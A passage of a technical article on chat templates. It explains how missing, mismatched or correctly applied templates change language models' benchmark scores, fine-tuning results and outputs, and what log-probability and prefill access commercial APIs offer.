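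The template can also change the format of few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the question. When the template is on, the harness by default turns each example into a user message and an assistant reply, according to its guide to chat templates. A prompt with five examples then contains five replies that appear to be the model's own, followed by a sixth question, whereas the plain-text prompt is one continuous document. A separate setting puts all the examples into a single user message, which keeps the two prompts more alike. Setting the number of examples explicitly also helps, since some tasks have a default other than zero.

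Even a space before the answer can change its score. On plain text, the harness puts a space between "Answer:" and the answer, so in its example about the color of the sky it scores " blue". In the template, the answer comes directly after the assistant's marker, and the harness scores "blue" with no space. Tokenizers commonly encode the two differently. Scoring " blue" after the marker could make a chat model look bad simply because its replies never start with a space. For the same reason, "Answer:" at the end of the user's turn isn't equivalent to "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's. The harness has a setting for text at the start of the reply, and when there is no template it adds that text to the end of the prompt. A researcher can use this setting to reproduce the arrangement in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

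The last setting is the system message. The harness can insert one, but if it doesn't, some templates add their own. If that text tells the model to be helpful or includes the date, the comparison measures the effect of those words along with that of the markers. The simplest way to find such additions is to have the harness print the first few prompts exactly as the model receives them.

### What commercial interfaces allow

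The full comparison requires base weights and a way to send text without the template. Log-probabilities make small effects much easier to measure. Companies that sell access to the leading closed models now offer little of this.

In 2023, OpenAI labelled its plain-completion interface "legacy" and had no plans to release new models through it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and October 23 for completion versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any of them among upcoming shutdowns. Log-probabilities are still available, but only for some models and settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove them from requests unless the reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1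 Sol don't.

Anthropic still documents an older completion interface in *Create a Text Completion*, but marks it as deprecated and tells developers to write the prompt as turns labeled "Human" and "Assistant". The page lists no option for log-probabilities. Anthropic also rejects prefills on Claude Fable 5.1, so an outsider can't start that model's reply with "Answer:".

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. In 2026, a reply to J_Kvt's thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, confirmed that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

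For most of these models, outsiders can obtain only one of the four scores, the one for chat weights in the template. They can paste an unfinished document into a user message, but the markers still surround it. They can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times, but rare answers require many samples. Distinguishing a 1% chance from a 2% chance takes about 2,300 samples of each, at 80% power and a 5% significance level. With log-probabilities, they could see the difference from one request per condition. They also cannot run log-probability benchmarks, because the harness supports those only on completion interfaces.

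Some commercial hosts of open-weight models give more access. For example, an interface documented by Microsoft, which supports the gpt-oss models, can return log-probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each step. But that interface takes chat messages, so removing the template still requires a completion interface or a copy of the weights.

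## What goes wrong when the template is missing or is the wrong one?

A faulty template rarely stops the software from running. The model still receives valid tokens and writes a response, so a developer may notice only that the answers are poor and blame the model. The quickest way to find the cause is to print the input exactly as the model receives it, first as text with visible line breaks and then as token numbers. Sebastian Raschka's website recommends both, along with reading a few raw outputs before other software cleans them up.

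| Fault | Likely symptom | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No template | The model continues the question, adds more questions or follows only part of the instruction | Whether the printed input contains any role markers |
| Another family's template | Answers drift off the subject or contain stray markup | Whether the markers match the template that came with the model |
| No generation prompt | The model continues the user's message, or writes plain text where a tool call belongs | Whether the input ends with the assistant's opening marker, if the format has one |
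| Two beginning-of-text tokens | Often nothing visible, perhaps slightly lower accuracy | Whether the first two token numbers are the same |
| No end-of-turn token | The reply runs on into a new user turn | Whether each finished message ends with the token, in training data as well as live input |
| Markers read as ordinary text | The model treats the markers as part of the subject | Whether each special token, encoded alone, gives a single number |
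| Fine-tuned in one format, run in another | Training seemed to succeed, but the new ability is missing | Whether a training example and a live request have the same markup up to the start of the reply |

### No template

It is easy to leave the template out by mistake because evaluation programs such as lm-evaluation-harness add it only on request. In early 2024, that program's template support was still in development. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) used an experimental version to measure how much worse chat models performed without templates.

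The test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or putting the title in double square brackets. Seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered every prompt with and without their templates, and all seven scored higher with them. Zephyr 7B, the weakest model, gained the most, 39 points. The best model, a version of Mixtral from Nous Research, reached about 63%. The 95% confidence intervals extended at most 4.25 points either side of a score, so chance can't explain a gain as large as Zephyr's.

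The markers may not account for all of the improvement. The templated runs also included the system message "You are a helpful assistant" for models that accept one. The published settings had no stop sequence and allowed 1,280 tokens per reply, so a model that failed to end its plain-text reply could have kept writing until it broke a word limit. All seven models are now long out of date, and the result is mainly of historical interest. The same is true of the later switch to chat templates by Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models, which had begun by September 2024.

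The gains were smaller but still large in a more recent test. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 job candidates for 17 occupations and had models score their résumés one at a time. They counted how often the better-qualified of two candidates received the higher score. Using the template raised that rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 32.1% to 55.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 28.7% to 57.6% for Gemma 2 2B.

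A program that ranked the same résumés by matching keywords got 48.8%. Anyone who tested the two smaller models without their templates would have concluded that the models were much worse than keyword matching. Their scores fell so far below half partly because Chen and Xiao counted ties as failures, so a model that gave every candidate the same score would get 0%. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models preferred weaker candidates.

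The models were still unreliable with the template. Chen and Xiao also rewrote each résumé without changing the candidate's qualifications, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. These rewrites changed 35.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions between two candidates on plain text and 29.6% with the template. For Gemma, the share rose from 36.3% on plain text to 45.6% with the template. So a missing template can explain poor accuracy, but restoring it may leave other weaknesses in place or make them more visible.

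### Another family's template

Hugging Face warns that models do drastically worse with the wrong markers, but its documentation gives no measurements. Two tests from 2026 suggest that the damage depends heavily on the model and on which format replaces its own.

Manacá-1B is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it on a Portuguese version of the Alpaca format, which uses a fixed introductory sentence and plain-text headings for the instruction and the response. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) put four factual questions to an unfinished version of the model in this format, ChatML, the Llama 2 chat format and the format of Vicuna, an early chat model. The model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote, was 0.656 in the Alpaca family of formats and 0.347 in the unfamiliar ones.

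The answers in the unfamiliar formats were completely off topic. In ChatML, a question about photosynthesis produced a description of a photo, and one about Brazil's states produced text about processors and hard drives. In the Vicuna format, a question about the football club Flamengo produced an invented fan forum thread. One answer in the Llama 2 format contained only formatting tags.

The right format kept the model on topic but did not make it accurate. Menezes and colleagues also tried five phrasings of the prompt within the Alpaca family and got five different false answers. The confidence figures are rough because the tests used so few questions and only intermediate versions of the model. The finding about off-topic answers is more convincing because the same failure appeared in all three unfamiliar formats.

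Gemma 3 12B gave nearly the opposite result. Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026), in *CaLLM*, compared the chat model in the Alpaca format and in its own template, with every other setting the same. They used two collections of tasks:

- TRACE-8 has eight varied tasks, including code completion, science questions, arithmetic and summaries. Gemma averaged 0.31 in the Alpaca format and 0.21 in its own, and its own format never did better on any task.
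- CITB-19 has 19 dialogue tasks. The averages were almost equal, at 0.34 for Alpaca and 0.35 for Gemma's own format, but individual tasks changed a great deal. Some tasks that required the model to write a response lost 0.4 to 0.8 in its own format, while tasks that required a choice or a label gained about as much.

The largest losses on TRACE-8 were on tasks with strictly structured outputs. Some of these losses probably come from the scoring method. A program compared Gemma's output with a short reference answer, so an introduction or explanation could lower the score of a correct reply. Even in the Alpaca format, Gemma scored only 5% and 7% on the two arithmetic tasks, which is implausibly low for a model of its size if the scores measured only arithmetic.

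Chat models also score higher without their template on some other benchmarks. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the template lowered maths accuracy on all six models tested. But differences in model size and in familiarity with the new format explain the contrast between Manacá and Gemma more simply than a general advantage for either kind of format. Gemma is about seven times larger and moved from special tokens to readable headings, which had probably appeared many times in the ordinary text it was trained on. Manacá moved from readable headings to symbols that meant little to it. A developer who has to depart from a model's own format is therefore safer using plain words than another model family's markup.

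### No generation prompt

Without the assistant's opening marker, the input ends just after the user's message, and nothing in it indicates that a reply comes next. vLLM is a widely used program for running open-weight models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case with Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model known for its ability to use tools. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the first attempt on vLLM produced 218.

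On vLLM, Kimi often wrote plain text and stopped when it should have called a tool. To find out why, a developer rendered the conversation with Kimi's template outside vLLM and sent the finished string to vLLM's plain-completion interface. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the template could produce good results, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

For security, vLLM passed a template function only the options that the function listed by name. Kimi's function accepted the generation-prompt option through a catch-all for unlisted options, so vLLM dropped the option without an error. Moonshot fixed this by adding the option to the function's list.

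The investigation found two other faults. When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template then inserted the list's programming notation into the prompt. vLLM also rejected tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from Kimi's format. The model sometimes wrote such identifiers after seeing nonstandard ones earlier in the conversation. After all the fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Because the developers tested the fixes together, the final count doesn't show how many calls had failed because of the missing marker alone. The experiment with the hand-rendered prompt is better evidence that the missing marker was the main problem.

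Adding an unneeded generation prompt is also a mistake. In training data, it would teach the model to follow an assistant's reply with the start of another. After a prefill, it would start a new turn when the model should continue the existing one. Hugging Face's software returns an error if a developer asks for both a new turn and a continuation.

### Two beginning-of-text tokens

A prompt can begin with two beginning-of-text tokens when applying the template and tokenizing are separate steps. *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* describes how a template writes the token into its string and the tokenizer then adds another when it converts the string to token IDs. The string looks correct when printed, so the duplicate shows only in the token IDs. In hpsun's *two BOS token id is right?*, a question about Llama 3.1 405B, the input began with the ID 128000 twice.

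Hugging Face recommends having the template render and tokenize the conversation in a single step. A developer who needs two steps should turn off the tokenizer's own special tokens when tokenizing the rendered text.

How much harm the extra token does is uncertain. In a 2024 talk published by AI Engineer, Daniel Han of Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, reported that Llama 3 models were less accurate when training examples began with two of these tokens and live prompts began with one. He said the same problem affected Mistral and Gemma. Unsloth's software now removes the extra token automatically.

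*Missing BOS token in tokenized text* describes a reward model, which scores other models' replies, that was trained without a beginning-of-text token. Its developers found that omitting the token changed accuracy by less than 1%. But they also removed the token when running the model, so its live input matched its training data. The two reports are compatible if a mismatch between training and live input causes more trouble than the number of beginning-of-text tokens does.

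### No end-of-turn token

A reply that runs on into an invented user turn can have three causes, and the raw output helps to tell them apart.

If the output contains the end-of-turn token and more text after it, the model ended its reply correctly and the software failed to stop. This can happen when the software stops only at the end-of-text token. Changing the stopping setting fixes it.

If the model never writes the end-of-turn token, the training data is a likely cause. The training replies may lack the token, or the developer may have excluded it from the loss by mistake when masking the user's words. Raschka advises on his website to check the mask at the end of every assistant reply, because the mask can be wrong even when the template is correct.

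The third cause is a fault in the conversation history. If one message lacks its closing token, the next speaker's marker appears in the middle of the previous speaker's turn. The model may then write in the wrong role or stop too early. Software that shortens long conversations can cause this fault by cutting partway through a message instead of between messages.

### Markers read as ordinary text

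A prompt can look correct on the screen even though the tokenizer has split its markers into fragments. This was part of the problem with using ChatML and the other chat formats with Manacá, whose tokenizer had no special tokens for them. Menezes and colleagues call the result structural noise. They also left the model without a stored template, so developers who use standard chat software and don't supply their own template can get the wrong format.

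Encoding each marker alone shows whether the tokenizer treats it as a special token. In PyTorch's Llama 3 example, the beginning-of-text marker produces the single number 128000 and the end-of-turn marker produces 128009. If a marker that should be special produces several numbers, the tokenizer is treating it as text.

Some markers, including Manacá's own headings, are meant to be ordinary text, so it isn't always a fault when a marker becomes several numbers. A marker that becomes a single number may still not work. PyTorch notes that Llama 3's additional special tokens are untrained in the base model, and recommends the base model's simpler format unless the developer plans to fine-tune the model.

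### Fine-tuning in one format and running in another

A developer who fine-tunes a model can choose the format, but then has to use that choice consistently. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested how much this matters, although their main subject was the variety of models' answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three epochs on the instruction data from Tülu 3, changing the format between runs. They then measured accuracy on six benchmarks:

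- GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. Each prompt included five solved examples.
- IFEval is the instruction-following test from the 2024 comparison.
- HumanEval gives the opening of a Python function and tests whether the finished function works.
- WebQuestions asks factual questions.
- MMLU tests academic knowledge.
- WSC273 asks which noun a pronoun refers to.

The scores are in percent.

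| Fine-tuned on | Run on | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval | WebQuestions | MMLU | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | Not stated | 26.2 | 18.0 | 25.6 | 9.2 | 54.1 | 81.7 |
| Template | Template | 39.4 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 48.7 | 74.0 |
| Template | No markers | 23.9 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 79.1 |
| No markers | No markers | 43.6 | 31.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 51.0 | 77.3 |
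| Template, with one-third plain samples | Template (implied) | 39.7 | 31.8 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 49.1 | 80.6 |
| Not stated | Randomly chosen templates | 43.9 | 53.4 | 26.2 | 5.7 | 50.9 | 74.7 |

The second and third rows use the same weights, so the difference between them is the effect of the template on a chat model. Removing the markers lowered the GSM8K score by 15.5 points and the IFEval score by about 14, bringing both down to roughly those of the base model. On these tests, a user who forgot the template would have got almost no benefit from the fine-tuning.

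However, the markers themselves were unnecessary. The model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned and ran without any markers scored 43.6% on GSM8K, slightly more than the model fine-tuned and run with a template. The two scored almost the same on IFEval. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, each model wrote 32 replies to every request, and a reward model chose the best. The model trained with the template did better when run with it than on plain text, but the model that never used markers did best.

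Yun and colleagues conclude from results like these that reply quality depends mainly on using the same format in fine-tuning and at run time, and much less on which format it is. Their table supports this for GSM8K and IFEval if one compares only the template and the format without markers, but the other columns support it less well.

On HumanEval, the mismatched model solved 50 of the 164 problems, while the two matched models solved 27 and 21. Yun and colleagues suggest that code already has a clear structure and that extra markup acts as noise. But that can't explain the score of 21, because that model had no markup at all.

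A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning ties the habit of replying to the format used in training. HumanEval requires the model to finish a function that has already begun, but a model that replies may introduce its answer or write the function again from the top. The scoring program cuts the output where a new function definition begins, so a correct function could lose everything after its first line break. The mismatched model presumably continued the code as a base model would. Reading the failed outputs would test this explanation.

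WebQuestions follows another pattern. The three runs with chat markers scored between 3.5% and 5.7%, while the two fine-tuned models run without markers scored 8.5% and 8.9%, whether or not they had been trained that way. The template cut the score of the same weights by more than half, although Yun and colleagues describe this benchmark as barely sensitive to format. Models chose from a list of answers, so a detail such as the space before each answer could be responsible. MMLU was the benchmark where format made little difference, as the same weights scored 48.7% and 48.8%.

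The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about consistency. It has the highest GSM8K score, and it beats the model with one matching template by more than 22 points on IFEval, a larger gap than the 14 points between the matched and mismatched versions of the template-trained model. Yun and colleagues say that this condition chooses randomly from a pool of chat templates "during inference", but they do not state which weights it used.

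If the multi-template condition used the template-trained weights, most of its templates were unfamiliar to the model. The least consistent condition then got the best result, which would directly contradict the claim. If Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model on the whole pool of templates, the formats did match, but the improvement over a single matching template must have come from something other than matching. Training on several templates might have made the model depend less on the details of any one.

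The second possibility seems more likely. Yun and colleagues say that they fine-tuned the same model on a range of structured prompts. The MMLU score also suggests different weights, because it is about two points higher than the template-trained model scored either with or without the markers. This evidence is indirect, though, and the table gives only one result per condition for a single small model. The unexplained 22-point gain needs to be replicated before anyone builds a training method on it.

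Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also depend on the format, according to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026).

The mismatch can also damage abilities a chat model already has. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight chat models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They first trained on plain sentences with no template, and the models became much worse at following instructions. They then put every sentence inside a user message and left the assistant's turn out of the training data. The models learned the facts and could still answer questions about them normally.

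One plausible reason is that the second method mostly changed what the models predicted inside a user's turn, and not what they wrote after the assistant's marker. But using the template was not enough by itself. Davidson and colleagues also tried putting a question in the user's turn and the fact in the assistant's reply, with the loss on the reply only, and this gave poor results too. When a developer adds knowledge to a chat model, which turn holds the new text can matter as much as whether the markers are present.

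## When does the correct template make a chat model do worse?

A chat model can score lower with the right template, correctly applied, than with no template. Yun and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for instance, completed fewer Python functions with its template than without it. In such cases T_chat is negative, because adding the markers lowers the score while the weights stay the same. The model may be worse at the task with the template, or it may only be wording its answers in a way that the test doesn't count.

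### Finding one sentence in a long text

The best evidence for a real loss comes from *On the Loss of Context-Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. In its example, the hidden sentence recommends eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and the surrounding text is an essay about addiction. The model has to complete "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", which is a prefill when the template is used and the end of the prompt when it isn't.

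These tests covered eight chat models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. There were 400 tests per model, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the hidden sentence. The score was recall, the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the output.

All eight models had lower recall with their templates. Three lost less than 1 percentage point, four lost between 2.5 and 4.9 points, and one fell from 99.3% to 84.7%. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall was 95.8% without the template and 92.1% with it.

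Fine-tuning alone did little to reduce recall. Without the template, every chat model's recall was above its base model's or within 3 points of it. So the chat models could still find the sentence, and most of the loss appeared only when the markers were present. Wang and colleagues did not run the base models with the template, so it is unclear whether the markers would also lower the recall of a model that had never trained on them.

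The prefill makes this result more convincing than a simple comparison of answers. It starts the model's sentence in both formats, so the model can't lower its score by opening with an explanation, and the 50-token limit leaves plenty of room to finish. A paraphrase could still miss some keywords. When Wang and colleagues removed the prefill, templated recall fell further for six of the eight models, and the weakest dropped to 72.0%. Longer introductions may explain some of that further drop.

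The loss also depended on the model and the length of the text. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 made no errors on texts shorter than 4,000 tokens. All the models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would miss a sentence.

### Where the attention goes

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and it draws more information from the tokens with more weight.

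The researchers added up the weight that the last token before the answer placed on the user's text and on the assistant's opening words, leaving out the template's own tokens and rescaling the rest. In every model, the template reduced the weight on the user's text and increased the weight on the assistant's words.

Their explanation is that a model writing a reply has to balance the user's words against its own knowledge and the words it has already written. If fine-tuning teaches it to rely less on the user's words, the markers identify which words those are, whereas without markers the same text is the earlier part of a document.

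The attention measurements alone are weak support for this. They cover one head in one middle layer. For each prompt, the researchers chose the head that gave the user's text the most weight without a template. A head chosen this way is likely to give the text less weight in the other condition, so the choice may have produced part of the decline. The shift also appeared in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on short texts, where they made no mistakes, so a model can evidently pay less attention to the user's text and still find the sentence.

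Wang and colleagues therefore changed the attention directly, a technique called steering. In one head per layer, they multiplied the weight on every token outside the user's text by a factor α between 0 and 1, then rescaled all the weights. If a(y) is the original weight on token y, the new weight is

a′(y) = a(y) / Z, if y belongs to the user's text
a′(y) = α · a(y) / Z, otherwise

where Z makes the weights add up to 1 again. Suppose the user's text has 60% of the weight and α is 0.5. Then Z is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the user's share rises to 75%.

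Steering needs custom attention code that rules out some faster implementations, so the researchers tried it only on two Llama 2 models. They added two reading tests, QuAC and DROP. The answers to QuAC's questions are passages in a given text, while DROP's questions require finding several facts and then counting, sorting or adding them. The scores are in percent.

| Test | Model | Template | Template with steering | No template |
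|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Needle | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| QuAC | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.3 | 13.4 | Not reported |
| QuAC | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11.8 | 12.3 | Not reported |
| DROP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 44.2 | Not reported |
| DROP | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.2 | 45.8 | Not reported |

For the 13B model, steering recovered about 45% of the recall lost to the template. This is better evidence of a causal link than the attention measurements, but the gain is only 1.7 points, and the researchers chose the best of six values of α on the same test.

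Wang and colleagues interpret the DROP results as a side effect of extra attention to the user's text, which helps a model find things but interferes with more complex work. The changes are too small to show this, since even the larger one, for the 13B model, is less than half a point. The lack of scores for plain text is a bigger problem, because without them there is no evidence that the template harmed either model on QuAC or DROP. The finding applies to locating a sentence and may not extend to reading in general.

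### Training a marker to undo the bias

In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Wang and colleagues trace the bias to training examples in which the reply hardly depends on what the user provided. A question about the capital of France would be one such example, because a chat model can answer it from memory.

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal et al., 2025) reports a related effect in which models relied more on the supplied text early in instruction tuning, then less as training continued. This happened with several datasets and in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. Goyal and colleagues blame similar examples, training texts that only repeat what the model already knows. The finding supports the explanation from training data, although a decline during fine-tuning doesn't show that the markers are needed to trigger it.

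Wang and colleagues used attention again to find the examples that did depend on the user's text. For each token of a reply, they took the weight from the head that attended most to the user's words, then averaged these weights over the whole reply. An instruction counted as context-dependent if the average exceeded 0.6. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, qualified, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, two other common datasets.

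As a proposed fix, the researchers added a new special token to the end of each context-dependent instruction, fine-tuned the model on the whole dataset, and put the token after every question at test time. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on three base models and three datasets, for nine comparisons in total.

- Scores on SQuAD, a test with answers in a short passage, rose in all nine pairs, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.
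- Scores on QuAC rose in eight.
- Needle recall rose in six pairs, stayed at 100% in two and fell slightly in one. The largest gain was for Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, from 34% to 70%.
- Ratings of general answers by GPT-4 rose in six pairs and fell in three. One of the three was the same Llama 2 model, which dropped from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

The new token works as role tokens do, by association with the replies that followed it in training. This makes the gains hard to interpret because the token may also pick up other features of the selected examples, as the researchers acknowledge. One such feature could be directness. These tests had no prefill, the needle answers stopped at 50 tokens, and on the reading tests the researchers kept only the first complete sentence. A token that made the model answer more directly would therefore raise its scores even if the model read the text no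 more carefully.

### Answers cut off after 15 tokens

Longer introductions had a much larger effect in a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and puts them in the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues had reported in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that random, irrelevant documents could make a model's answers more accurate. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues reproduced this odd result, then changed the settings to find its cause.

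Each prompt contained an instruction, up to 14 random documents in the main comparison, one document with the answer, and a question someone had typed into Google. The instruction was to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or write "NO-RES" if no document contained one. A program marked a response correct if it included an accepted answer. The original experiment had given chat models plain text and stopped every response after 15 tokens.

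The table shows the accuracy of two chat models, in percent, as Mazuryk and colleagues changed these settings.

| Settings | Llama 2, no random documents | Llama 2, 14 random documents | Llama 3, no random documents | Llama 3, 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 15 tokens | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Template, 15 tokens | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Template, 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
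| Template, 100 tokens, simpler instruction | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

With 14 random documents, the template cut Llama 3's accuracy from 67.9% to 35.2%. The outputs suggest that this happened because answers were cut off at the 15-token limit, not because the model got worse at picking out the relevant document. One question was about the origin of the surname Mora, which the relevant document gives as Spanish. The output said that the answer could be found in a document, gave that document's eight-digit number, and ended after the first letter of its title. Assistants tend to introduce an answer and cite its source, which can use up all 15 tokens. The scoring program then records an error even if the model was about to answer correctly.

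The error counts fit this account closely. According to Mazuryk and colleagues, truncated outputs made up 46.0% of templated Llama 3's errors with no random documents and 73.6% with 14. Multiplying these figures by the error rates gives truncated errors as a share of all responses:

No random documents: 0.325 × 0.460 ≈ 15%
14 random documents: 0.649 × 0.736 ≈ 48%

All other errors stayed between 17% and 18% of responses, so truncation can account for the whole drop from 67.5% to 35.2% as the number of documents grew. Presumably a model given 15 documents is more likely to specify which one it used. Most of the truncated responses would probably have been correct if they had been allowed to finish, since raising the limit to 100 tokens brought accuracy to 80.8%.

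The increase from 67.9% to 80.8% doesn't establish that the template helps once the model has room to answer, because both the format and the token limit changed. Mazuryk and colleagues give no score for plain text with a 100-token limit, so the two effects can't be separated.

The template had the opposite effect on Llama 3 when there were no random documents, raising its accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5% under the same 15-token limit. Without the template, 73.6% of the model's outputs contained worksheet-style blanks, often followed by another instruction to extract the answer, and nearly all of these outputs were wrong. Adding random documents made this failure much less common, which explains why irrelevant text seemed to improve Llama 3's answers.

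With no random documents, Llama 2's templated accuracy reached only 54.7% even at 100 tokens, still below its plain-text score. About half of its remaining errors contained "NO-RES", although the answer was in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 81.3% after the researchers removed that option and the five-token rule from the instruction. Most of the apparent failures to find the answer were therefore responses to the instruction's wording. This was still a fault in the model's behaviour, but a developer could fix it without changing the template.

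Under the final settings, 14 random documents lowered Llama 3's accuracy by only 2 points. Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with about 7 billion parameters also scored between 83% and 87% with that many documents. The relevant document was always next to the question, the easiest position, so these results are consistent with the needle test. They show that a chat model in its template can ignore a good deal of irrelevant text.

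### Maths with no room for working

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* tested six chat models on the same 200 maths problems with and without the chat template. All six did worse with the template, and two scored close to zero. The researchers ran this test to choose a prompt format for their main study, which was about running a model's layers in a different order.

The models had almost no chance to reason before answering. The prompt told them to output only the final answer, in a box made with a typesetting command. The researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode and cut off every response after 50 tokens. A response without a box counted as wrong.

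The prompt also contained a solved example, 1 + 1, with the answer 2 in a box, and ended with "Answer:". Without the template, the natural continuation is another boxed answer. With the template, the example and the problem were both part of the user's message, and the model began a new reply, which could start with an explanation or working.

A larger comparison in the same paper, on 10,000 problems, helps test this explanation. One templated prompt presented the solved example as a real exchange, with the question in a user turn and the boxed 2 as the assistant's reply. Another also prefilled the start of the model's next answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

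| Model | Plain text (200 problems) | Same text in the template (200) | Plain text (10,000) | Template, example as an exchange (10,000) | The same with a prefill (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
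| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 18.2 |

All six models did worse on the 200-problem test, but for two of them the difference is too small to be strong evidence. Qwen3-8B lost half a point, which is one problem, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 2 points, which is four problems.

The large losses mostly disappeared when the example became an exchange. Llama 3.2 3B went from 18 points below its plain-text score to less than half a point below. Qwen3-32B went from 39 points below to nearly 17 above, partly because 38.6% of its plain-text answers had no box, compared with 0.2% in this version of the template. The wording of the instruction and the grading program also differed between the two formats, so the position of the example may not explain all of the improvement. Still, these models could clearly solve the problems inside their templates.

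A smaller loss remained with the prefill, even though every answer had a box. Five of the six models scored 1 to 4 points lower with the template than with plain text. On 10,000 problems, differences of that size are unlikely to be chance. They could have come from the changes in wording and grading, or from a real effect of the template on answers that a model has to give immediately.

A test that leaves no room for working also misses much of what these models can do. On the hardest fifth of the problems, Qwen3-32B got 5.6% right on plain text with a limit of 50 tokens and 37.0% with 1,024. At 50 tokens, three-quarters of its responses had no boxed answer, so the score depended heavily on whether the model answered immediately.

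The paper compares the two formats at a higher token limit only once, with Qwen2.5-3B answering two sets of arithmetic word problems, ASDiv and MAWPS, from a prompt without the solved example. With a limit of 512 tokens, the template lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3% on ASDiv and from 69.6% to 63.3% on MAWPS. With a limit of 50 tokens, accuracy was higher with the template, rising from 0.4% to 40.1% on ASDiv and from 0.6% to 36.3% on MAWPS, because on plain text the model started to reason and was cut off before it reached the boxed answer.

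This loss of about 6 points remains unexplained. Chance is an unlikely cause because ASDiv has 2,305 problems, and 512 tokens should be enough for simple arithmetic. However, the templated version also included a system message, and some answers may still have lacked a box. To find out whether the model made more arithmetic mistakes, researchers could run both formats with the same words and the same grader, and count the unfinished answers.

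Of these losses, only the one in the needle test is probably real, because both formats started the answer the same way and left room to complete it. Llama 3's collapse with 14 documents came from the limit on answer length, and the near-zero maths scores almost certainly came from that limit and the layout of the prompt. The remaining differences of a few points in maths could be real or come from the tests.

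## Where do base models beat chat models, and is the template the cause?

Base models beat chat models mainly at predicting what people will write or choose. The template is not the main cause, because in two large comparisons from 2026 the base models kept their lead when both kinds of model received plain text. But the template can widen the gap, and in one older question-answering test it accounted for most of the gap.

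### Predicting people is not the same as answering well

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 60% of people accept a certain offer and 40% reject it. Model A gives acceptance a probability of 60%, and model B gives it 95%. Both have the right favourite. But their average losses, measured as in pretraining by the negative log probability of what actually happened, are:

A: −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67
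B: −(0.6 · ln 0.95 + 0.4 · ln 0.05) ≈ 1.23

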